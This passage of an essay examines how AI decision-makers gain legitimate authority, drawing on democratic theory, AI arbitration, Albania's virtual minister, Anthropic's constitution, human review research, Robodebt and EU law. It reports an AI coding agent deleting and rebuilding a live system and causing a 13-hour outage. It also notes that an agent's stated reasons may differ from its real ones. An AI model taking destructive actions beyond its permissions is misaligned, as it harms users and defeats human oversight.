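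The main difficulty is working out who counts as affected, and so who may vote, before the result is known. Suppose a city votes on whether to let homeless families from the next town apply for its flats. If it votes yes, the decision affects those families, so they should have had a vote. If it votes no, nothing changes for them, so arguably the decision didn't affect them and they had no right to vote.

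In 2007, Goodin concluded that the all-affected principle must include everyone whom any of the possible decisions could affect. The city could have spent the money for its flats on a clinic in another country, so the people who would have used that clinic count too. Goodin accepted that ideally we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", and that the task is to find a workable approximation. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that people wanted to use the principle to decide where to draw the boundaries of a democracy. Goodin's version sets no boundaries, so any workable version has to get them from somewhere else.

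Including too many people can also do harm. Goodin thought voters with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz objects that they may vote out of prejudice. Suppose a city has 200,000 voters, including all 1,000 applicants, and the other 199,000 split 51 to 49 against giving homeless families priority. Their majority of 3,980 would outvote the applicants even if all 1,000 voted in favour.

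The principle also leaves unclear why being affected should give anyone a right to a say, an objection that *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* develops. Ruth lost out on a flat because of Leila's application, but she had no right to a say in whether Leila applied.

A rival principle gives a vote only to people who are subject to a government's laws. Under it, the housing applicants who live in the city would have a say when the council sets its criteria, but no say over the developer, which makes no laws. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) argues that this principle has serious difficulties of its own and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

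The all-affected principle is more useful if influence doesn't have to mean a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a public meeting and rules that oblige decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. They also suggest using the principle as a warning, so that someone investigates when a decision badly affects people who had no influence over it. Applicants in 50 cities can't sensibly vote on how a developer trains its model, but the law could require the developer to test whether a new version treats applicants' doctors' letters differently, publish the results and answer objections from tenants' groups.

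### Agreement between the parties

The clearest way to authorise an AI decision-maker is for everyone involved to agree to it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued only through documents. The association's announcement with its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) describes the process as voluntary. Both parties first check that the AI has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the AI's proposed decision, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

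Businesses have been slow to use the AI arbitrator. It had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association says it cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration, so the lack of awards suggests that a lower price isn't enough to win consent quickly.

The parties can also agree to the use of AI before any dispute arises. But a small builder may have to accept an AI clause to get the contract, which makes the consent less voluntary. Consent to arbitration also doesn't necessarily cover AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a decision in Canada that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI.

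The applicants' agreement can't authorise the housing agent, because they are competing for the same flats. If each applicant independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to the agent, the chance that all 1,000 would agree would be about one in 23,000. Letting objectors go to a human official would help, but the city would then have to decide how many flats to reserve for each group, and the applicants might not agree on that either.

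### Appointment by a government

Albania tried to authorise an AI system by giving it a job in government. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella, which had started as an assistant on the government's website for public services. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption.

The appointment gave Diella the title of minister, but the president's decree on the new government made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the system. This is sensible, because a company that loses a contract needs someone who can be questioned in parliament and removed from office. Calling the system a minister could make it harder to hold Rama to account if the government blamed Diella for an unpopular decision.

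Rama was elected and appointed Diella, so it has a stronger claim to democratic authority than software bought by a procurement team. But an election gives a prime minister only the powers the law attaches to the office. If the law requires officials to assess bids, the prime minister can't remove that requirement by appointing software. Voters also can't judge Diella's record on contracts unless the government publishes how each bid was scored and who set the criteria.

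### Rules a developer writes for itself

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document explains how Claude should behave and which considerations should take priority when they conflict. Publishing it helps with the problem of undisclosed rules by letting people outside the company see some of its policy choices.

In the constitution, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. It tells Claude to judge legitimacy by asking whether they gained the power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether the power is subject to meaningful checks, and whether they are using it openly.

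Judged by its own questions, Anthropic does reasonably well on openness, at least about the rules it has published, but less well on process. It gives itself the final say over Claude's training and oversight, and says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible, not because it is especially wise. That is a good reason for Claude not to choose a different overseer for itself, but it doesn't show that the public has authorised Anthropic to make choices that affect housing applicants.

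The applicants also have little place in the constitution's chain of command. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and its users, and an applicant whose file a housing agent reads may be none of these. Claude should still be honest with applicants and consider their wellbeing, but it doesn't represent their interests. They would therefore depend on what the city tells the agent to do and what Anthropic allows a city to do.

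Abiri sees the same limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't explain why Meta should have so much power over public speech. "Procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship," Abiri writes. A legislature could supply some of that authorship by setting limits on every developer's rules.

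### When a private body refuses people

Private companies make many decisions that no election will ever authorise. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin considered this problem in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), which asks when American health insurers may refuse to pay for a treatment. People disagree about which treatments deserve limited money, so Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for a fair process, which they call "accountability for reasonableness":

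1. The insurer makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
3. Patients can appeal, and the insurer revises its policies when new evidence or arguments show that it should.
4. Someone enforces the other three conditions, either a regulator or the industry itself.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent stops paying for home nursing after 14 days because most patients have recovered by then. The insurer publishes this rule, and the reason is relevant, whereas protecting the share price would not be. Of 1,000 patients the agent refuses, 100 appeal and 60 of them win. Under the third condition, the insurer should pay for those 60, change the rule and recheck the 900 patients who didn't appeal, because so many successful appeals suggest that the rule is wrong.

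These conditions don't give patients a vote, and people can disagree about who counts as fair-minded. Daniels and Sabin saw them as contributing to public debate about limits on care, not replacing it. The conditions suit private companies better than elections would, and a company can't meet them just by being accurate. The fourth is the most important in practice, because an insurer that profits from refusals has a reason to neglect the other three.

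An AI agent makes the second condition harder to check, because the reasons it states may not be the ones behind its decisions.

### What do human reviewers catch?

The most common safeguard is to have a person check the agent's decisions. Job seekers value this highly, but Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers may defer to a system or make its decisions less accurate.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova ran an online experiment in which people could adjust recommendations from an algorithm or another person. People were about seven percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust the recommendations. But they adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less than a person's, and they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was especially inaccurate. Overall, their changes made the final decisions worse.

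People don't always defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. Civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination. Reviewers may therefore miss a system's mistakes when those mistakes match their own stereotypes. Training or publicity about discrimination might help.

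When mistakes are rare, even a careful reviewer can introduce more of them than they correct. Suppose an official rechecks 900 refusals, 10 of which are wrong, and recognises 60 per cent of the wrong ones but mistakenly reverses 2 per cent of the right ones. The official would correct six mistakes but also reverse about 18 correct refusals, so three-quarters of the reversals would be wrong. If the official instead rechecked only the 100 refusals that applicants appealed against, including eight of the 10 mistakes, the same error rates would lead to about five corrections and two wrongful reversals. Appeals make the reviewer's job easier because applicants often know which decisions are wrong.

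This doesn't help people who don't know how to appeal. The city could itself add files to the pile, such as those close to the cut-off or those where the agent gives different answers on different runs.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that reviewers seldom get what they need: the evidence behind a proposed decision, enough time to assess it, and the power to stop it. Without these, a required review mainly protects the organisation, which can blame the person who clicked "approve". They describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's permissions were too broad. It required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but had never extended the rule to the agent.

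In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people usually can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. Green would instead require a public body to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. To test oversight of the housing agent, the city could slip 20 files with known mistakes into the reviewers' pile and publish how many they caught.

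### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-documented failures of automated government, used a simple rule rather than an AI agent. From 2015, the government compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records, and in 2016 automated much of the process. If someone didn't supply other evidence, the system calculated a debt by averaging their annual income, which produced false debts for people with irregular earnings.

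Officials used to check many discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for records. The new scheme left that job to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. At the scheme's height, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week.

The ministers in the chain of delegation had all been properly appointed, but Parliament had never passed a law that allowed them to treat averaged income as proof of a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful without new legislation, and a royal commission later found that the cabinet had been misled about this.

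People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge the ruling in a higher court, but it kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn about the ruling. Each successful appeal helped one person and left the rule in place, which is what Daniels and Sabin's third condition is meant to prevent.

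The scheme ended only after a case reached the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had claimed from one recipient, Deanna Amato. The following year it agreed to refund about A$720 million. In 2021 a judge who approved a settlement found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and in 2023 it called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

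Robodebt's rule was simple enough for one tribunal member to find the mistake by reading a file. A similar mistake by an AI agent could be much harder to find, because it might affect only people whose letters use certain words. The agent would also be better at answering complaints, so fewer people might reach a tribunal.

### What the law gives decision subjects

A deployer usually can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was unusually easy, with one victim, one cause and a tribunal that could hear it.

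In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the protections depend on the law that allows the automation.

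The main weakness of Article 22 is the word "solely", because an organisation can try to avoid the rule by having someone approve each decision. European data protection authorities say that this person must have real influence over the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that supplies rankings to a city may therefore have duties under Article 22 even though the city sends the letters.

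The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment and in deciding who gets essential public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must tell those affected that the system is in use. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

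Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk, so it may be of little use until the classification rules apply.

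New York City's law on hiring software relies on audits instead. Employers must have covered tools audited for bias and tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues note that employers don't have to provide one. A rejected candidate could read the audit, request an alternative, and still have nobody to review the decision.
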